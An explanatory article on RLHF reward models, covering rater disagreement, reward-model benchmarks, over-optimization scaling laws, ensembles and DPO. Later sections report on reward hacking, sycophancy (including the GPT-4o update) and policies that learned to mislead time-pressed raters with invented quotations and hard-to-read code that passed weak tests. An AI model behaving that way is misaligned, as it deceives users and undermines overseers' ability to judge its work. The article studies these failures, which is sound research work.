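In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two sets of human comparisons in which several raters had judged each pair. Raters' preferences conflicted on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Those rates alone don't show that tastes differ, since four raters who were each right 84 percent of the time would also split on about half of all pairs. The researchers found better evidence by reading a sample of the conflicts. Length was a factor in about 40 percent of them, and an ambiguous request in about 20 percent. Raters disagreed, for instance, over whether a question about gold and silver necklaces deserved 53 words or 356. Factual and other errors in the outputs played a part in 14 percent of the MultiPref conflicts and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 ones. The researchers sorted the conflicts by hand and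 agreed only moderately on the causes.

Raters disagree much less about some qualities than about others. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that raters had opposite overall preferences on 46 percent of MultiPref pairs but agreed completely on 87 percent of the harmlessness judgements.

An ordinary reward model gives each output one score, so when tastes differ it can at best predict the more popular choice. It should still score the two outputs close together. But Zhang and colleagues found that reward models scored such pairs about as far apart as pairs that raters agreed on. One of the strongest models at the time gave its higher-scored output an 84 percent chance of being preferred when raters agreed, and 76 percent when most raters had called the pair a tie. Reinforcement learning would then push the policy toward one side of a question that divides people.

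Models still make many errors even when the task is to predict a particular person's preferences. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests this, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76 percent on every group of topics.

### Average accuracy and rare mistakes

A reward model can be accurate on held-out pairs and still be a poor training target, as Liu and colleagues point out in their survey. Its accuracy is an average over outputs like those in the test set, but reinforcement learning changes which outputs the policy produces. If the reward model overrates some kind of output, the policy produces more of that kind, and a mistake that hardly affected the average becomes common.

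*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a model that has three possible outputs for a prompt. It produces each of two ordinary outputs 49 percent of the time and a bad one 2 percent of the time. Suppose the reward model scores the better ordinary output 1, the other 0 and the bad one 1.5. It would then correctly rank about 92 percent of the pairs of different outputs drawn from the model.

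When β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 1, the bad output's share in the ideal policy grows from 2 to about 5 percent. When β is 0.1, the share grows to 86 percent. The reward model and its accuracy on the starting model's outputs are the same in both cases.

The summarization project measured how well its reward models worked when the outputs changed. On pairs of summaries from policies already trained with human feedback, the models agreed with raters only 62 percent of the time. Part of the reason is that these summaries were harder to tell apart. On the hardest pairs, even the researchers agreed with each other only about 65 percent of the time. ROUGE, the older formula, fell from 57 percent agreement on the supervised models' summaries to 50 percent on those from the policies trained with feedback, no better than guessing.

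### Later tests

The first widely used benchmark for reward models was *RewardBench* (2024), which covers chat, reasoning and safety. For each prompt, the reward model has to give the better of two outputs a higher score. Scores soon approached the maximum, and one 70B model reached 95.0 percent, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). The scores became less informative as they rose. The developers of one popular training set had to remove 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench's prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores produced worse policies.

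In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the test harder by using mostly unpublished prompts from real users and having reward models pick the one correct output among four, so guessing gives 25 percent. The 70B model that had scored 95.0 on the old benchmark scored 76.5 on the new one. The best reward model, which had only 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1.

A year later, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose language model, as a judge. They then gave it written guidance that a model had derived from 100 examples for each kind of prompt.

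| Kind of prompt in RewardBench 2 | Best reward model, 2025 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with guidance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6% | 69.1% | 84.4% |
| Exact instructions ("answer without the letter u") | 66.3% | 45.0% | 76.1% |
| Mathematics | 77.6% | 70.7% | 84.7% |
| Safety | 96.7% | 68.0% | 96.4% |
| Staying on topic | 98.4% | 88.6% | 92.3% |
| Average of these five | 84.7% | 68.3% | 86.8% |

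The improvement came on mathematics and exact instructions, where the best reward model of 2025 had been weakest. On the other three categories, the guided judge matched that model or did worse. The judge may also have learned from the guidance how the benchmark defines a good answer, which would explain the jump on safety, where the right answer depends on a policy about what to refuse. Written criteria did not always help. Qwen3-8B's average fell from 57.0 to 50.6 percent when it wrote its own rubric for each prompt before judging.

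Most of the answers in RewardBench 2 have a definite fault. For example, a program checked whether outputs obeyed the exact instructions, and two language models had to agree on which outputs were factually accurate. Accuracy at predicting what people prefer has risen much less. Wang and colleagues compared many reward models on pairs judged by people. The best, an 8B model, was right 70.6 percent of the time, although it scored 78.2 on RewardBench 2. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes and applies its own criteria, which reached 76.7 percent on a different set of human preferences. The three datasets differ too much for a precise comparison, but both results are close to the 72.4 percent that InstructGPT's reward model reached in 2022.

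The same split appears on RM-Bench, a benchmark designed so that style gives no advantage. The best scores in Chen and colleagues' comparison were 94 percent on safety and 86 on mathematics, but 71 on chat and 67 on code. The strongest general-purpose judges in both their comparison and Wang and colleagues' comparison date from 2024, so newer models could well do better, particularly where a judge can work out the right answer itself.

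Human preference may be the more useful thing for a reward model to predict. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites a 2025 study that compared several tests of reward models and found that accuracy on human preferences best predicted how well RLHF would turn out.

Even a good benchmark score is a weak guide to how well a reward model will train a policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers from the same policy, and the models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they chose. In reinforcement learning, the scores distinguished only the poorest reward models from the rest, and those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy when they were built from a different language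 model than the one being trained. As with WebGPT, selecting among answers has the advantage that the reward model judges only the policy's ordinary outputs.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the accuracy measure, which counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful. Measures that accounted for how much damage an error does in training usually predicted the results better, though some of these predictions were still weak.

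## What happened when models were trained hard against a reward model?

By 2020, a reward model could judge an ordinary summary about as well as a single rater could. Stiennon and colleagues tested how hard they could train a policy against such a model before its scores became useless. They trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and had raters compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. As the policies moved further from the supervised model, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher predicted scores went with worse summaries.

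For a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, one policy with a KL divergence of 250 wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It described a broken fridge and a dispute over rent in almost the same words and with the same run of question marks, and many of its summaries ended in "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

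Tests on later versions of the reward model suggest where the pleading came from. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3B reward model scored the summary higher with the question about two thirds of the time, and the 6.7B model about a quarter of the time. Both models also undervalued brevity. When a rater had improved a summary by shortening it, other raters preferred the shorter version about three quarters of the time, but the reward models did so less than two thirds of the time.

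Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 2,048 summaries per post and kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or a reward model. Summary quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward model.

### Two reward models from one dataset

Having raters judge a policy repeatedly during training is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues devised a cheaper test. They split about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. One model supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, while the other only scored the policy's outputs during training, as a test set would. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the model supplying the reward gave higher average scores. Real improvement in the outputs should have raised both scores together, so the gap shows how much of the reward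 came from the peculiarities of one model.

Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. The test probably understates the problem, because it detects only the mistakes that the two models don't share, and models trained on the same raters' choices can make the same mistakes. When Bai and colleagues asked raters to judge policies at different points in training, the policies had improved a great deal, but not by the amounts the scores predicted.

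A policy can be over-optimized for one goal and undertrained for another. Bai and colleagues' early, overcautious policies had harmlessness scores near the top of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. Their helpfulness scores were still well inside the normal range.

Bai and colleagues also noticed that for much of training the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. They explained that a small change in the policy changes the reward in proportion to the size of the step, but changes the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. They conjectured that a policy in this range is only producing more of certain outputs it could already produce, and that new skills might begin where this relationship no longer holds.

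### A model in place of the raters

Neither project could trace the whole rise and fall precisely, because each point on the curve requires many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, solved this by replacing the raters with a model. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these labels.

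The researchers then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one proxy at a time. They used either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs, and recorded the gold score throughout. They set the starting policy's average gold score to 0 and measured gains in standard deviations of that score. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence.

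Two formulas fitted the gold score R closely:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, the constant α sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. Their values come from fitting the curves and differ between the two methods. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence follows from n alone:

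KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If an output scores higher than a fraction u of the policy's outputs, keeping the best of n makes it n·u^(n−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives the formula. The table shows the gain for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Outputs drawn (n) | KL divergence, in nats | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
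| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gain peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2.5 here, and then declines. In this example, drawing 64 outputs, as WebGPT and GopherCite did, gives over 90% of the largest possible gain. Drawing 60,000 takes over 40 times as much computation as drawing 1,400 and gives a worse answer.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but it worked better at larger distances than the alternatives they tried. According to this formula, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value at 2.7 times that distance.

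Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, and it over-optimized more slowly per nat. KL budgets are therefore not comparable across the two methods. The curves looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared the methods at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

### Why the gold score falls

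Gao and colleagues related their results to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They thought two of the several effects the law covers mattered here.

The milder effect is ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus a random error, and both follow a bell curve. Choosing outputs with high proxy scores then partly selects for positive errors. The expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(error)). If the error has half the variance of the gold score, a proxy gain of 3 brings an expected gold gain of 2. This kind of noise shrinks the expected gain by a fixed proportion, but it can't make the expected gold score go down.

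Gao and colleagues instead attributed the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may learn that length is good without limit, and the policy then writes answers past the point where length helps. OpenAI had seen this in other InstructGPT experiments, where optimized policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

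One example in the paper is the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters rated "A sponge" the best of 10 answers, and its gold score was 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single questions don't follow the smooth average curve, and the gold model makes mistakes too, since it scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the correct answer.

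Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures only the gap between a proxy and its labels, and not the gap between those labels and what people really want. The proxy and the gold model are also the same kind of network with similar pretraining, so they probably share some errors, and the measured decline is likely to be milder than the one a person would see. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas might fail for stronger policies.

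### What moved the peak

Larger reward models allowed more optimization and higher gold scores, because β shrank smoothly as they grew, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size. Gao and colleagues interpret this to mean that a larger reward model scores unfamiliar outputs more reliably but loses about as much to ordinary noise.

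More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, but training for four passes over the same comparisons had no effect.

Policy size had less effect than the researchers expected. They compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one gained less because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy therefore did not exploit the reward model any faster, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

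At a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, which earlier projects had relied on to keep the policy close to familiar text. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping training early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a developer still has to know where to stop, and can't use the proxy score to find that point because it keeps rising.

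### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposed that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the maximum KL divergence developers allow.

Their argument treats training as a search for the best item in a large pool. Assume that the true quality of each possible output is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. A KL budget of K lets a policy choose from roughly e^K draws, which limits the gain to σ√(2K). The data impose a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs and give no information about the rest. If a fraction p of those outputs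 is relevant to a new prompt, then

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Suppose K is large and p is 1, meaning that every comparison is relevant to every prompt. The limit is then 4.45σ with 10,000 comparisons and 5.39σ with 1,000,000, so a hundred times as much data raises it by about 21 percent. If only one compared output in a hundred is relevant, the same increase in data raises the limit by 37 percent, from a lower starting point. The bound also implies that the budget K should grow with the logarithm of the relevant data. With p at 1, K should be about 10 nats for 10,000 comparisons and about 14.5 for a million.

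The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1 percent. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 percent, which was too close to distinguish the two logarithmic rules. With the larger proxies, statistical tests favored the square root. When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, the growth was similar but the fit was slightly looser.

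The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is good, but it comes from simulated raters and from selecting or reweighting existing outputs. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, and they located each peak using the gold score, which real developers can do only by collecting new human judgements. Their theory assumes that whoever chooses the outputs to compare knows nothing about their quality, so it doesn't cover projects that collect comparisons on an improving policy's outputs.

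### The same decline without a reward model

Since 2023, many developers have skipped the separate reward model. The best-known alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It takes the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β and solves it for the reward, which gives

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)]

plus a constant that is the same for every output to a prompt. DPO puts this expression into the loss that ordinarily trains a reward model. The policy then serves as its own reward model, and no reinforcement learning stage is needed.

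*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that over-optimization still occurred with DPO and two related methods. The study trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on OpenAI's Reddit summarization data and had GPT-4 compare their outputs with the human summaries. As the KL budget grew, win rates rose and then fell. With loose budgets, the models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest models over-optimized almost at once. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Correcting for length changed the shape of the curve but did not prevent the decline, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long answers.

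The result is puzzling because a DPO policy never generates outputs for a reward model to misjudge. Rafailov and colleagues explain it with a small example in which a prompt has three possible outputs and the data contain two comparisons, one where A beat B and one where B beat A. The loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. A policy that produces each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does a policy that almost always produces C, provided it splits the remaining probability evenly between A and B. No one has judged C, and the loss does not penalize it. Real comparisons cover a tiny share of all possible outputs, so probability can move to text that no rater has seen.

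### Fresh comparisons

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, as Anthropic did each week. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round add up. If developers divide a total distance d into k rounds, the gold score becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra gain from k rounds is βd log k, so going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to 16. Fresh data reduce the damage from unfamiliar outputs but don't recover the loss from ordinary noise, which is part of α.

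*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a simulated rater and small models. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but some remained after four rounds with every method tested, and most methods gained little after the third round. Training each new reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting from the supervised model in each round was reliable, whereas policies that continued from an over-optimized version often failed to recover.

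Anthropic's data suggest that the gains diminished partly because better replies are harder to tell apart. Its final reward model agreed with raters on 74 percent of the first round's held-out comparisons but on only 67 percent of those from newly trained policies. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's outputs less varied, so each round yields less diverse comparisons. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by having raters talk to several versions of the policy at once.

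### Several reward models at once

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust any output on which their scores diverge. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons, varying only the order of the data and the random starting values of the final layer. As the reward, they tried the average of the five scores, the lowest score, which is more cautious, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the scores.

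Suppose four of five reward models give an output 2 points and the fifth gives it 0.5. The average is 1.7, the lowest score is 0.5, and the variance-penalized score is 1.52 if it equals the average minus half the variance. A policy rewarded with the average can still gain from an output that one model badly overrates, whereas a policy rewarded with the lowest score gains only if all five overrate the output.

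Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with open models, and in some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 outputs, both cautious rewards avoided over-optimization entirely. With the noisy labels, the cautious rewards improved the final gold score by up to about 75 percent over a single reward model, while the plain average still over-optimized. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rewards reduced over-optimization but needed a small KL penalty to remove it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which reduced performance considerably.

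These results are encouraging, but a reward model again judged the outputs. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) looked at what the policies wrote and found that ensembles reduced the problem without eliminating it. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than ensembles whose members, like Coste's, differed only in fine-tuning. Separate pretraining takes much more compute, and running several models on every output adds to the compute needed for training. *UMM-RM*, a 2025 paper on combining reward models, describes versions that need less compute because they share most of one network or average the models' parameters.

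Even when the reward models in an ensemble were pretrained separately, some exploits received high scores from all of them, because the models had learned from the same comparisons and made similar mistakes.

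## Which weaknesses of human judgement did training exploit?

Collecting more comparisons or using ensembles of reward models does little to correct errors that most raters share, and reinforcement learning can turn a slight shared preference into a fixed habit of the model. In an early example from 2019, raters favored copied sentences. Later raters tended to prefer answers that were long, confidently worded or in agreement with the user.

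### Length

Raters often have good reason to prefer a longer answer, because it can contain more. Reward models exaggerate this preference. Stiennon and colleagues found that theirs undervalued summaries that a rater had improved by shortening.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined how much of the gain from RLHF comes from longer answers. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on three public datasets: comparisons by WebGPT raters, technical answers from Stack Exchange ranked by upvotes, and conversations in which a model had written both the good and the bad replies. They sorted outputs by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared reward-model scores before and after training within each group. If scores within the groups stay the same and the model only shifts towards longer answers, the whole gain comes from length.

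They also trained policies without a reward model, using the reward 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length. For the WebGPT questions, L was 156 tokens, so an answer of that length received a reward of 1 and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens received 0.5, regardless of its content.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Model-written conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
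| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the supervised model, after RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins for the longest of 8 supervised answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2 percent figure is rough, because the trained WebGPT policy wrote so much more that few of its answers had a counterpart of similar length. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the share was 15 percent. Simulated raters built on OpenAI's models judged the wins, and they may favor long answers themselves. That bias can't explain everything, because on the WebGPT questions the policy trained on length beat the supervised model with answers averaging only 118 tokens, while the longest of eight supervised answers averaged 141 tokens and did not. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevents padding and repetition, so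 a policy pushed to write more has to become more descriptive. Whatever the explanation, training on the learned reward model achieved little more than training on length alone.

The WebGPT raters leaned only slightly towards longer answers. Always picking the longer one would have matched their choices 55.7 percent of the time. But the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model learned little from most of the comparisons, and where it was confident it usually favoured the longer answer, even when that was wrong.

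Stronger KL penalties and discarding long outputs made answers shorter, but usually lowered reward and win rates. On Stack Exchange, balancing the data so that long answers no longer won more often than short ones produced a policy that wrote shorter answers than the supervised model and beat the ordinary RLHF policy 57 percent of the time. On the WebGPT comparisons, the same step cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, close to guessing. The reward models were small, and length mattered less in OpenAI's summarization work.

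### Confidence

Raters can easily see how long an answer is, but checking its facts takes work, and they tend to treat a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it well. Raters were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and marked the errors in each output, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

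| Instruction to the model | Outputs in which raters marked a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters marked the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most, 2.2 percent compared with 24.6 percent. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per style, so chance could account for the differences they found between styles, but hardly for the gap between their figure and the raters'.

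Raters' overall impression of an output affected their judgements of specific errors, even when they were asked about each kind of error separately. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included outputs that answered a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked more factual errors in them, although being off topic does not make a statement false. The researchers think raters form a first impression and then find errors to match it.

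A second group of raters gave only an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered that score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though good answers may simply sound more assertive. The evidence that RLHF made models more assertive is weaker. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with the same overall scores, but the models differed in many other ways.

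### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to seek a user's approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a mistaken belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to a correct answer with, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it.

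To test whether raters had encouraged sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. Its effect was modest, since no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

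The researchers then tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. An explained correction usually scored higher than the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply scored higher 45 percent of the time. The researchers had made the test hard by picking the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts at each false reply. Raters without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

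During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly slanted its feedback to please users and repeated their mistakes. But it was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and selecting the best of up to 32 answers with the same preference model reduced some forms of sycophancy.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, suggests that raters care less about agreement than the preceding evidence might imply. It separated warranted from unwarranted agreement with the user's claim. In Anthropic's helpfulness data, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent. The gap was often largest where the user was right. Even so, a reward model trained on such data may learn to reward agreement in general, and a policy trained against it can then agree with users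 who are wrong.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it attributed this behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

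Within days, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. It reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company did not publish a test that isolated the cause.

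OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the new reward. In a small trial, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had noted that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The company had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the disagreement.

### Hard questions and short deadlines

In all these cases, a good judge could still have told the better answer from the worse one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied tasks where that is difficult in the time available. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. Both tasks have known answers, so the researchers could check whether the raters'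 verdicts were correct.

The policies were 7-billion-parameter models. For reading, the researchers trained them with one of two reward models. One was fitted to people's judgements of such arguments, and the other was a general model fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, the researchers designed the reward to imitate a hurried rater. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

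The researchers then had 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computing or electronics judge answers from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer, while the students had ten and could run the code.

| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers that raters approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
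| Wrong answers that raters approved, before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved, after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed, so the higher approval came mostly from wrong answers that had become more convincing. The reading policies invented better quotations and statistics and stopped contradicting themselves. The programming policy wrote code that was hard to read, and its faulty programs often passed all of a rater's tests, even though training had rewarded it for passing different tests. When the researchers trained on the true answers instead, correctness rose and false approvals increased much less.

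The reading result has a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the effect to bugs. The training code had cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens, which in nearly nine cases out of ten left out what the policy needed to answer. The reward model never saw the passage. When Chandna and colleagues gave the policy and the reward model the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, its accuracy rose above 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did not repeat the study with human raters. They also did not retrain the programming policy, though the code had cut its prompts too in about a third of cases.

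The original researchers replied that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because people in a hurry can't check a long document either. That is a fair reason to withhold it from the reward model, but not from the policy, which can then raise its reward only by arguing better. The reading experiment therefore shows what training does when the judge can't check an answer and the policy can't find the right one. It probably overstates the effect on a policy that can find the right answer. The programming result is stronger evidence because most of its prompts were complete.

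### Why harder tasks make this worse

When raters compare two short summaries, their mistakes are mostly random. On tasks too hard for them to check, their mistakes favor answers that look right, and there are also more wrong answers that they can mistake for right ones.

Suppose a policy answers 70 of 100 easy questions correctly, and raters approve 90 percent of the right answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones. They approve 63 right answers and 3 wrong ones, so 95 percent of the approved answers are right. Suppose instead that the policy answers only 20 of 100 hard questions correctly, and raters approve 80 percent of the right answers and 41 percent of the wrong ones, the rate for Wen's task-specific reading policy before RLHF. They approve 16 right answers and about 33 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the rewards go to wrong answers from the start of training.

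The incentive to answer correctly also weakens as the policy becomes more convincing. If raters approve 41 percent of wrong answers, replacing a wrong answer with a right one can raise the chance of approval by at most 59 percentage points. At 65 percent, the rate after training, the increase is at most 35 points. Collecting more judgements of the same kind does not change these limits.

### Better raters

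There is evidence for the objection that these studies used hurried or untrained people, and that better pay, more time or help from a model would reduce the errors. OpenAI's raters stopped favoring copied summaries after the company changed how it trained and paid them, and its expert testers sensed the problem with GPT-4o that its users had missed.

The way a project collects comparisons also seems to affect how strongly they favour agreeable replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that preferred replies were only 1.5 points more agreeable in Community Alignment, a dataset of judgements from people in five countries, compared with 10.6 points in Anthropic's data. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable reply, while voters on Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable one by 23 points. These datasets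 contain different prompts and replies, so the raters may account for only part of the difference.

Paying for accuracy was not enough to prevent errors in Wen's experiment. The researchers screened out careless raters and paid the rest more for correct verdicts, up to $9 for a confident and correct judgement of a program. Readers used all three minutes they were allowed, both before and after RLHF. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests, yet their error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent.

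More time would probably have helped the raters. The dataset's correct answers came from three to five people who had no time limit. An ordinary reader needs about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, five times as long as Wen's raters had, so a project could get reliable verdicts on such questions for several times the price. More time stops being a workable remedy when a task takes a specialist days, or when nobody knows the answer.

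Help from a model costs less, but in OpenAI's 2022 tests, raters who read model-written critiques still missed more than half of the flaws people had planted in summaries. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers had rarely tested other forms of assistance, such as debate between models or automatically generated test cases, on subtle errors that mislead people.

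## Could model feedback replace human raters?

Raters' time is expensive, and short deadlines cause many of the mistakes that training exploits. In 2022, researchers began testing language models as a replacement for raters in making the comparisons, a bolder remedy than helping raters. They called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The rest of the procedure can stay the same as in RLHF.

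### A written constitution

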